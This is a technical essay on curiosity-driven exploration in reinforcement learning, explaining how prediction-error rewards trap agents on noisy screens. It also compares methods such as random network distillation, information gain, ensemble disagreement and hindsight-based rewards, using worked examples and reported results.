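Designers reward agents for surprise because many tasks give rewards so rarely that the agent has little else to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting keys and opening doors, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key once in every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in every few million. An agent that learns only from the game's points gets zero at nearly every step, so it can't tell which actions bring it closer to a reward.

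Prediction error can replace the missing points. A model predicts badly where it has had little training, so its errors tend to be largest in places new to the agent. An agent rewarded for those errors will head for new places without anyone having to mark them.

### Prediction error as a reward

The basic algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent, in state s, chooses an action a.
2. A forward model, usually a neural network, predicts the next state from s and a.
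3. The agent acts and observes the actual next state s′. Its reward is the squared error of the prediction, ‖ŝ′ − s′‖², where ŝ′ is the predicted state.
4. The forward model trains on what happened, so that it predicts the same event better next time.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

The fourth step, training, is supposed to keep the agent moving by removing the errors that attracted it. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first system of this kind to 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how the controller gets "bored" with situations that its model has learned to predict and turns to others.

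Schmidhuber warned in the same paper that in an environment with any randomness, the controller "will focus on parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable". He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions rather than prediction error, but designers kept returning to the error because it is much easier to compute.

Rewarding prediction error also works surprisingly well where there is little noise. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with no other reward. The agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how they encoded the screen. They learned to stay alive because dying sends a player back to the start of the game, which they already predict well. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers are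 good at putting new sights where the player is supposed to go. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than a random one.

### The four rooms scored by surprise

In the four-room world, the average reward for each visit, in bits, is this:

| Room | First visit | Second visit | Third visit | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clue room | 1 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.469 |
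| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore stays in the static room. Locking that room gets the agent to go to the clue room and learn the hidden bit, but it then stays there for the 0.469 bits of noise, because the other two rooms give no reward.

Scoring by squared error doesn't change the order. Suppose the agent encodes a static pattern as four numbers, with a 1 for the pattern on the screen and a 0 for each of the other three. The best prediction is 1/4 for every number, and its squared error is always 0.75. If the agent encodes the two clue symbols the same way, with two numbers, the error in the clue room starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.18.

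### Features that leave out what the agent can't affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) begins with an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be in the next image, so its error on the pixels stays high, even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the model to predict only things that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as a vehicle someone else is driving.

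Their method replaces the pixels with learned features. A network encodes each observation s as a list of numbers φ(s). An inverse model then takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on these guesses shapes the features. Since the position of a leaf doesn't help anyone guess the action, the features have no need to record it. The forward model predicts the next features instead of the next image, and the reward is

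r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.

In the four-room world, the agent's actions are its choices of room. The features only have to distinguish a pattern from a blank, a symbol and a meal to identify the choice. They can be identical for all four patterns. A forward model that predicts such features makes no errors in the static room, so the reward there drops to zero, as intended.

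Unfortunately, the clue room's reward drops to zero too. Its two symbols also reveal nothing about the agent's action, so the features can merge them, and the agent loses its reason to find out the hidden bit. Burda and colleagues warn more generally that features learned this way may miss important things the agent can't immediately affect. The vehicle with another driver could be one of them, since its position seldom helps to guess what the agent just did.

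Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional VizDoom maze with nine rooms, where the agent earned 1 point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From a starting point 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest, while agents with a curiosity reward did, whether the reward was based on learned features or on pixels. From 350 steps away, only the agent with learned features succeeded, and only in 66% of its runs. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the agents reached the vest, so adding just any extra reward was not enough.

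To test resistance to noise, they covered 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with learned features still got a perfect score from 270 steps away, but the pixel-predicting agent struggled. This is good evidence that the features filtered out the noise, but weaker evidence about the noisy-TV trap, because the noise filled the same part of the picture wherever the agent went. If a flickering strip added 2 bits to every room in the four-room world, the ranking of the rooms would not change. The pixel-predicting agent probably struggled because the noise drowned out the rest of its reward, not because it had found a noisy place to stay.

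### A television with a remote control

To test the noisy-TV problem directly, Burda and colleagues built a maze that also had nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

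They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both for an agent with Pathak and colleagues' features and for one whose features came from a network with fixed random weights. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, but they had a task reward as well as a curiosity reward, so this doesn't show that agents with only a curiosity reward would have left the television.

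The learned features fail when the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's action. Suppose the screen in the static room holds its pattern until the agent presses a button, which replaces it with one of the other three at random. The inverse model has to infer whether the agent pressed the button or waited. If the features merged two of the patterns, a change from one to the other would look like waiting, so they have to distinguish all four. But the forward model still can't predict which of the three patterns comes next. Every press yields log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of surprise and waiting yields none, so the agent keeps pressing.

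Surprise-seeking agents can get stuck even without a TV screen. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes agents in randomly generated mazes that had two minutes to reach a goal as often as they could. Surprise-driven agents started shooting, which the paper compares to changing the channel in the maze with a TV. The paper's method rewards an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from those in its memory. The view after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so shooting earns little reward.

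### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues changed the question that the agent's model has to answer. In random network distillation (RND), the method that reached the maze exit every time in Furutanpey and Dustdar's comparison, the agent doesn't predict the future at all. A target network with random weights, which never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains to produce the same list. The reward is the predictor's error:

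r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor tends to get these meaningless numbers right for observations like those it has trained on and wrong for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

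They expected the method to resist noise after listing the possible causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the correct answer may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may fail to find the best version of it. Only a lack of examples tells the agent that it is somewhere new. A fixed target removes the randomness by giving every observation exactly one correct answer. The next frame of static is unpredictable, but once it is on the screen, the target's output for it, f(x), is fixed. A suitably designed predictor can also represent the target exactly.

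For a fair comparison, they also trained an agent that differed only in the question. Its model received the current observation and action, and had to predict the random features of the next observation. These are the final average scores:

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No curiosity reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
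| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the future scored less than one with no curiosity. Burda and colleagues watched it go back and forth between two rooms. They had used "sticky actions", a common setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the player's last action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore can't know whether its next step will take it into the other room, so the prediction error never goes away. The agents for Private Eye and Pitfall! behaved similarly.

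Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience, so they keep looking new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two other drawbacks of RND: the random network needs careful initialization, and the reward eventually disappears because the predictor gets good at everything.

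### How many new frames a trap contains

The fixed target gives each frame one correct answer, but a noisy screen can keep supplying frames that the predictor hasn't trained on. The size of this effect depends on how many different frames the screen can show. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes RND as a soft way of counting visits. The effect is easy to calculate with exact counts.

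Suppose the agent in the four-room world gets a reward of 1/√n for an observation it has seen n times. After n visits to the dark room, the reward for a blank is 1/√n. After n visits to the static room, the agent has seen each pattern about n/4 times, so the reward for a pattern is 2/√n. An agent that always picks the room with the highest reward will keep the rewards roughly equal, so it visits the static room four times as often as the dark room. By the same calculation, it visits the clue room 1.6 times as often as the dark room and the kitchen just as often as the dark room, so it spends 53% of its time in the static room.

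That is wasteful, but the agent still sees every room. With 16 patterns instead of four, the share rises to 82%. If no frame ever repeats, as with random pixels on a screen of any size, every frame earns a reward of 1 and the agent never leaves. A real RND agent may escape because its predictor can generalize from one frame of static to the next, but we would need an experiment to find out whether it does so quickly enough.

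Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In MiniGrid, a world of small connected rooms seen from above, they changed an action that did nothing so that it filled about half of the next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise but poorly with it. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. With curiosity as the only reward, RND and the inverse-model features both beat pixel prediction in the ordinary games, but got trapped when the new action was available.

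Mavor-Parker and colleagues think that RND fails when the trap holds many new states, which agrees with the counting example. The failure of the inverse-model features is a little more puzzling. The features only had to distinguish a photograph from a game frame, so they could have left out every other detail of the photograph, but they evidently kept enough to go on producing errors.

### Where the noise comes from

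These experiments used several kinds of noise, and a defence that works against one may fail against another. The noise that Pathak and colleagues added to their images is present at every step, as sensor noise often is. Hou and colleagues write an observation as g(s′, a) + ε, where the new state s′ and the action a determine g, and ε is noise independent of both. If ε is equally strong everywhere, it hides what the agent could learn but doesn't attract the agent to any particular place. A camera, however, produces grainier pictures in poor light. If the grain in the dark room took one of eight equally likely forms, each visit would give a reward of 3 bits, and a surprise-seeker would choose the room over the static.

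If a screen is always on, the agent has to go to it to see the noise and loses the noise by turning away. Inverse-model features can also filter the noise out, because the picture doesn't depend on what the agent does. Noise that the agent switches on is a worse problem. Training encourages the features to record it because it depends on the agent's actions, and if the switch is one of the agent's ordinary actions, as in the altered video games, the agent can produce the noise anywhere.

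Unmodified games contain traps too. Burda and colleagues wrote in their large-scale study that they built the maze because they hadn't seen the effect in games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found it in gameplay videos of an agent with inverse-model features playing Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters a new maze. The agent endlessly drove between mazes and dropped dynamite because it couldn't predict the banks' locations or the explosions.

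Its score went up while it did this. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of their paper, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain that a bank sometimes reappeared right on top of the car. They found that the car's coverage of the maze fell sharply just as the score rose. A designer who judged the agent's exploration by its score would have thought it was improving.

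Sticky actions are a borderline case. The agent that went back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge suggests that an agent can trap itself with them, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that it can't, because the emulator repeats actions whatever the agent does. An agent can choose to stand at the edge of a room, where one repeated step can change the whole screen. In the middle of a room, a repeated step hardly changes the picture.

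An agent can get stuck even if nothing in its world is random. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or missing information leads to the same problem, and Schmidhuber had seen a related difficulty in 1991 with parts of the environment that are hard to learn. Suppose the static room shows its four patterns in a fixed order. An agent that remembers the last pattern will soon predict the next one perfectly, and its reward will fall to zero. An agent without memory can do no better than give each pattern a probability of 1/4, so it will collect 2 bits per visit for as long as it stays, just as if the patterns were random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot, which could get stuck watching another robot if it doesn't understand what the other robot is trying to do.

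### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hou and colleagues compared the older methods with newer ones in MountainCar, a simple control task in which the state is a car's position and speed. They divided the possible states into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed. Each figure is an average of five runs.

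| Reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, noise available | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The inverse-model features went from nearly the best result to the worst of these four, as expected when the agent controls the noise. RND lost a smaller share, but it had covered less than half of the cells even without noise. The freezing may also explain part of every drop, because an agent that used the extra control at random would stand still about half the time. The last row is Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards improvement in prediction.

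They also built a three-room 3D maze to test two kinds of noise. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it did nothing. All the older methods explored less with noise than without, and the photographs reduced exploration the most. In Space Invaders, the method that had scored best in the ordinary game scored zero when doing nothing produced photographs, so rankings from environments without noise are a poor guide to performance in noisy ones.

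Papers on some newer methods report no such losses. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) calculates the agent's reward by comparing learned features that reflect how states follow one another in time. In a 256-by-256 grid with a region of random colours, its agent still visited every square. The colours therefore did not trap it permanently, but a record of which squares it reached can't show how long it spent looking at them.

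Bhaskara and Wang's experiment directly measures where an agent spends its time. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The left half follows fixed rules, the right half is pure noise, and the agent starts on the border between them. Their method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, produced a more accurate model of the learnable half than RND, visit counts or plain prediction error did. In *Curiosity-Critic*, a blog post about the paper, Bhaskara gives the share of late training steps that agents spent in the learnable half. It was about 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level and about 70% for one that had to estimate it. The agent rewarded for plain prediction error entered the noisy half within the first few thousand steps and never left, so its share was 0%. An agent moving at random from the border would have spent about 50% of its time in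 the learnable half.

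## Separating noise from ignorance

A surprise-seeking agent stays with static because its reward includes the noise in each observation. A designer who knew how much was noise could subtract it from the reward. The reward in the static room would then drop from 2 bits to 0, and the first visit to the clue room would earn 0.531 bits instead of 1. But an agent in a new environment doesn't know how noisy each place is, and has to estimate this from the same observations it is learning from.

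### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter worked out in 2013 what an agent with unlimited computing power should do. Such an agent has a list of environments it might be in, each with a probability w. It predicts by averaging over the list, and after every observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two agents of this kind. The entropy-seeking agent maximizes the surprisal of its observations under the averaged prediction. The information-seeking agent, the one from 2013, maximizes the expected value of

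Σ w(ν | o) log₂ [w(ν | o) / w(ν)]

where the sum runs over the environments ν on the list. This is the information gain about which environment the agent is in, and active inference would call its expected value epistemic value.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two agents behave identically if no environment on the list is random. Each environment then predicts exactly one observation, so an observation can be surprising only by ruling some environments out. Once randomness is possible, noise distracts the entropy-seeker from finding out which environment it is in. The list for the four-room world has two entries, one for each value of the hidden bit. Both give every static pattern a probability of 1/4, so no pattern changes w, and the information-seeker has no reason to look at the screen.

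When the list contains every computable environment, no program can compute the averaged prediction exactly. Practical methods replace the list with one or a few neural networks, and most of their failures come from this approximation.

### A coin of unknown bias

Even the ideal agent doesn't ignore noise that is new to it. Suppose a coin replaces the screen in the static room, and the agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

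After many tosses, the agent's belief about the bias is close to a bell curve with a variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses. One more toss multiplies the variance by about n/(n + 1). The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the toss is expected to lower it by

½ ln[(n + 1) / n] ≈ 1/(2n)

The natural logarithm gives this in nats, and 1 nat is 1.443 bits. For a coin that has landed heads exactly half the time, the figures in bits are these:

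| Tosses so far | Expected surprise of the next toss | Expected information gain | Approximation 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.158 | 0.361 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.00072 |

A surprise-seeker would collect 1 bit per toss forever. The information-seeker's reward keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the agent leaves only if something else is worth more. It won't leave for the clue room, because the gain there shrinks even faster. If a bit of information is worth 1 point and a meal 0.01 points, the agent will go to the kitchen after about 70 tosses. In an experiment that stopped after 50 tosses, this agent would look the same as a trapped one.

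How long the agent stays depends on how many unknown quantities its model contains. Video-game agents often see frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 pixels. If the model treated each pixel as a coin with its own unknown bias, each frame would be worth 7,056 times as much as one toss, and the agent would need about half a million frames before it preferred the meal. If the model assumed that all the pixels shared one bias, about 70 frames would be enough. An agent can therefore spend most of its training watching a noisy screen even though its objective is correct and its calculations are exact.

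### Information gain in a neural network

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used information gain as a reward for simulated robots. What their agent learns about is θ, the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state. In an ordinary network each weight is a number. Theirs is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a width, so the network also represents how unsure it is. If φ stands for all the means and widths before a transition from one state to the next, and φ′ for their values after the agent has learned from it, the reward is

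r′ = r + η D(q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ))

where r is the task reward and η sets the strength of curiosity. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the transition in a memory.
2. It calculates how learning from this one transition would change the means and widths, using a single optimization step, and measures the divergence between the new and old distributions.
3. It divides the divergence by a typical value from recent trajectories (an average of their medians) and adds the result, times η, to the task reward.
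4. After a batch of trajectories, it trains the network on random samples from the memory, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

Houthooft and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a single distant reward, such as driving a car out of a valley or getting a simulated cheetah to run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Agents rewarded for the prediction error of the same kind of network also did badly, while those rewarded for information gain reached the goal in most cases. These tasks had no noisy screen, so the results show that information gain can guide exploration, but not that it resists noise.

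The method takes a lot of computation because the agent must calculate a small update to the network for every transition. The method also depends on how well the bell curves describe the network's uncertainty. Houthooft and colleagues treated the weights as independent. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that a more accurate approximation, used with the same policy-learning algorithm, made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tried.

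The division in step 3 can keep the reward from fading. After 1,000 tosses of the unknown coin, the next toss is worth 0.00072 bits. If the agent has been tossing the coin for some time, the typical gain over its last hundred tosses is about 0.00076 bits, so its reward is 0.95 instead of almost nothing. Houthooft and colleagues intended the reward to reflect relative differences between transitions, and they expected these differences to disappear once the network had learned everything. But the dark room and the kitchen offer no information, so the coin's reward always stays higher than theirs, even counting the 0.01 points for the meal.

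### Disagreement among several models

A cheaper way to tell whether an agent is ignorant is to train several models and see whether they agree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) describes an agent with k forward models, each of which predicts the next state from the current state s and the action a. Its reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

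where fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. After each round of exploration, all the models train on the transitions that the agent has collected, and the policy learns to seek out disagreement. In a new place the models have had no relevant training, so they make different guesses. With enough data on a noisy screen, they should all predict the average frame. That prediction is wrong every time, but the models agree on it, and the reward goes to zero.

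The method takes more computation as models are added, and it works only if disagreement among the models reflects how much the agent has left to learn. Suppose each model estimates the coin's chance of heads, p, by counting. If each model counts its own n tosses, the variance of their estimates is about p(1 − p)/n, which falls at the same rate as the information gain. If they all count the same tosses, their estimates are always identical. After a single toss that lands heads, every model predicts heads with certainty, so the agent leaves having learned almost nothing about the coin.

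Neural networks that start from different random weights don't agree quite so quickly. But Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues warn in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) that groups of these networks, called ensembles, often converge on the same outputs too early and are hard to train when the networks are large.

Models can also keep disagreeing about noise. Networks commonly learn in steps of fixed size. If a model moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards each new outcome, its estimate for a fair coin never settles. Its long-run variance is (0.1/1.9) × 0.25 = 0.013, the same as for an average of only 19 tosses. Models trained on different samples of the tosses will keep disagreeing by about this much, however long the agent watches. On a noisy screen, the disagreement over every pixel adds to the reward.

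Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that ensembles using disagreement explored MiniGrid about as well with the noisy action as without it. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, however, the ensembles did poorly when the noise was random photographs. Independent random pixels hurt them considerably more than photographs did in Mario. The researchers give the same explanation as for random network distillation, that the trap contains too many new states.

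### Bayesian surprise in a latent space

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, wanted a measure of information gain that needed neither an ensemble nor an update for every transition. Their model describes each transition with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the next state s′. One network predicts a distribution for z from the current state and action. A second network gives a revised distribution once the agent has seen s′. The reward is the divergence between the two:

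r = D(q(z | s, a, s′) ‖ p(z | s, a))

Both distributions are outputs of networks that the agent already has, so the reward costs little to compute. Together with a third network, which reconstructs s′ from z, they train to maximize

E[log p(s′ | z)] − β D(q(z | s, a, s′) ‖ p(z | s, a))

where E is an average over the revised distribution. The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second, with weight β, discourages the model from putting anything into z that it couldn't have predicted from s and a.

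To test the method against noise, Mazzaglia and colleagues included a random number in Mountain Car's state and gave the agent an action that replaced it with a new one between −1 and 1. Using this action froze the car in one version and let it keep rolling without power in the other. The table gives the share of 100 position-and-speed cells that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car rolling |
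|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| VIME | 89.6% | 69.4% | 84.1% |
| Disagreement | 90.9% | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Error in inverse-model features | 91.8% | 28.8% | 17.3% |
| Random network distillation | 67.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Random actions | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12.6% |

The random agent also lost coverage, 23% of it in the frozen version and 16% in the rolling one, because it wasted time on the extra control. VIME and disagreement lost about the same share in the frozen version and no more in the rolling one, so their losses don't show that the noise attracted them. The noise probably did attract the other two established methods, which lost more than half of their coverage.

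Latent Bayesian surprise did best, but its protection may depend on how strong the noise is. The latent variable z describes a single transition, not a lasting fact about the environment, so a model that recorded each static pattern in z would gain 2 bits of "information" on every visit. If β is 1, the reconstruction network predicts bell curves with a variance of 1, and the agent encodes a pattern as one 1 and three 0s, then training would leave the pattern out. Recording it would improve the first term by only 0.375 nats, half the squared error of 0.75 that it removes, but would add ln 4 = 1.386 nats to the penalty. The static room would therefore give no reward.

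If the screen is ten times as bright, with one 10 and three 0s, the improvement is 37.5 nats and the penalty is still 1.386, so the model records every pattern and the agent is back to 2 bits per visit. With the dim encoding, the model would also leave out the symbols in the clue room, where the improvement is 0.25 nats and the penalty 0.693, so the agent would have no reason to look at them. The random number in Mountain Car stayed between −1 and 1, so that experiment doesn't show how the method would handle noise with larger values.

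Mazzaglia and colleagues also used a common test with images of handwritten digits, in which one digit leads to a predictable next image and another leads to a random one. By the end of training, latent Bayesian surprise and disagreement gave nearly equal rewards for the two kinds of transition, while random network distillation and inverse-model features still gave more for the random kind.

### Subtracting a predicted variance

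The aleatoric mapping agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues keeps prediction error as its reward but subtracts an estimate of the noise. Its network has two outputs, a prediction μ̂ of the next state and a variance σ̂² for each number in that prediction. The reward is

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − w Σ σ̂²

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. At each step the agent compares the next state with μ̂, computes the reward and trains the network to reduce

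Σ [(s′ − μ̂)² / σ̂² + b ln σ̂²]

The first term rewards a high variance wherever the errors are large, and the second penalizes a high variance. The method needs only one network and takes little more computation than plain prediction error.

The designer's choice of b, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues call the uncertainty budget, matters a great deal. For a given average squared error m, the loss is lowest when σ̂² = m/b. On a noisy screen that the network has learned as well as it can, the average reward is then m(1 − w/b). With w and b both equal to 1, the noise cancels exactly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried several settings in MiniGrid, where they counted newly visited states, and in Mario, where they measured the greatest distance covered:

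| Game | w | b | 1 − w/b | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

When the formula leaves most of the noise in the reward, as in the rows with 0.8 and 0.9, the noise ruins exploration. Exact cancellation worked in Mario but failed badly in MiniGrid. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute the failure to MiniGrid's mostly empty observations, which make the network tend to predict no variance. Another likely cause is that they replaced negative rewards in MiniGrid with zero. Errors on a noisy screen fall both above and below their average, so removing the negative differences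 makes the average reward positive, and the agent is again rewarded for watching the screen.

With well-chosen settings, noise hardly affected the agent in MiniGrid mazes of four and six rooms. In Mario and Space Invaders, the agent beat ensembles, random network distillation and inverse-model features when the noisy action was available, though the last two did better when it wasn't. In Bank Heist, where random bank locations trap an agent with inverse-model features, the agent that predicted pixels discovered that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could drive around the maze almost indefinitely. It explored extremely well in two of its five runs and well in two others, but stopped exploring in the fifth.

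Over-subtraction can also make an agent stop exploring too early, although this doesn't happen in these games. Suppose the agent knows the true noise in the clue room, a squared error of 0.18 when it encodes the two symbols as two numbers. With w at 2, the first visit has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. The expected error then falls to 0.295, so a second visit would have a reward of −0.065. The agent would avoid the room from then on, even though it was only 90% sure of the hidden bit.

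A worse mistake is to take ignorance for noise. If the static screen shows its four patterns in a fixed order, the agent could learn to predict them all, but until it does, its average squared error is 0.75, the same as for random patterns. A network can learn that its errors average 0.75 long before it learns the order. The predicted variance then cancels the reward, and the agent leaves before it has collected the data it needs to learn the order. The loss also divides the error by the variance, so a higher variance weakens the training of μ̂. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees that the subtraction removes only noise, and that the variance is least reliable in places unlike those the network has seen, which is where an explorer needs it.

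Hou and colleagues retested the aleatoric mapping agent in 2025, in their version of Mountain Car. Without noise, it visited only 33.0% of the cells, just over a third as many as the ensemble. Since there was no noise to subtract, the network may have been treating its own ignorance as noise, although they did not test this. When the agent could switch on noise, its coverage fell to 13.2%, less than a quarter of the ensemble's. In the test with handwritten digits, it learned to give equal rewards to random and predictable transitions, but it needed about 400 training steps, compared with about 150 for Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress.

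These results don't rule out subtracting noise. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent that subtracted the true noise level spent more time in the learnable half than the agent that subtracted an estimate, and the whole difference came from having to estimate the noise.

### Describing the noise after the event

Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but once they know what the die showed, they can explain it completely because they understand the game. Jarrett and colleagues base their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, on this observation. It rewards an agent when the agent can't explain an outcome even in hindsight.

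The method treats every outcome x′ as a fixed function f of the situation x, the action a and a noise variable z. In the four-room world, z could be a random number between 0 and 1. The screen shows pattern 1 if z is in the lowest quarter, pattern 2 if it is in the next quarter, and so on. In the dark room, z makes no difference. An agent that sees pattern 3 can infer afterwards that z was between 0.5 and 0.75, and from this it can reconstruct the pattern without error. The reward is

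r = (1/λ) ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

where λ balances the two terms. The second term keeps z from containing anything about the situation or the action. Without it, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. The reconstruction would then be perfect from the start, and the agent would have no reason to explore anything.

1. After each transition, a generator network produces z from the situation, the action, the outcome and some random input.
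2. A reconstruction network computes the outcome from the situation, the action and z.
3. A critic network trains to pick out the z that belongs to a given situation and action from those of other transitions. If it can, z contains something it shouldn't.
4. The generator and the reconstruction network train to lower both terms of the reward, while the policy trains to find places where the reward is high.

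Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if λ is small enough, the reward is at least the divergence between the true and predicted distributions of outcomes, and that it falls to zero everywhere once the networks fit perfectly. Plain prediction error also stays above this divergence, but levels off at the entropy of the noise. In practice the critic's term stayed close to zero, so they used only the reconstruction error as the policy's reward.

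They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method from 2022 that rewards errors in predicting learned features. The addition requires a generator and a critic, but no ensemble. They first tested it in a maze with four moving obstacles and a marker behind each. The agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. They trained each agent three times with no task reward.

| Kind of noise | BYOL-Explore | With hindsight | Random network distillation |
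|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four | Reached all four, then lost interest |
| Obstacles moved at random | Rarely got past the first two | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels on a quarter of frames | Did worse | Explored as well as without noise, after a slightly slower start | Did worse |
| Random pixels whenever the agent did nothing | Did nothing, endlessly | Explored as well as without noise | Did much worse |

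In Bank Heist, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once, while the version with hindsight reached much higher scores. After 1.2 million training steps, the hindsight version had nearly 20,000 points when it also received the game's own reward and about 2,000 when it did not, but by the end of training the agent without the game's reward was ahead. Jarrett and colleagues used the score to measure exploration, which can mislead in this game because points come from robbing banks and destroying police cars. The agent that Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw driving freely around the maze could do so because it robbed no banks.

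Montezuma's Revenge gives better evidence because Jarrett and colleagues counted the rooms that each agent discovered. With sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms. It still found about a quarter fewer rooms and scored about three quarters lower than in the ordinary game. Jarrett and colleagues explain that hindsight can stop the noise from attracting the agent but can't make the game easier to play when the controls are unreliable. Without sticky actions, the agent with hindsight explored as well as BYOL-Explore. The researchers also tested ten hard Atari games with sticky actions and saw improvements in most of them, but they trained each agent only once per game.

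The method can fail if z is too small to describe all the noise, because the noise it misses still counts as reward and may be concentrated in one place. A z that is too large is harder to keep free of information about the situation and may slow learning. Jarrett and colleagues used a z of 256 numbers in every environment without tuning the size. Hou and colleagues left this method, VIME and latent Bayesian surprise out of their comparison.

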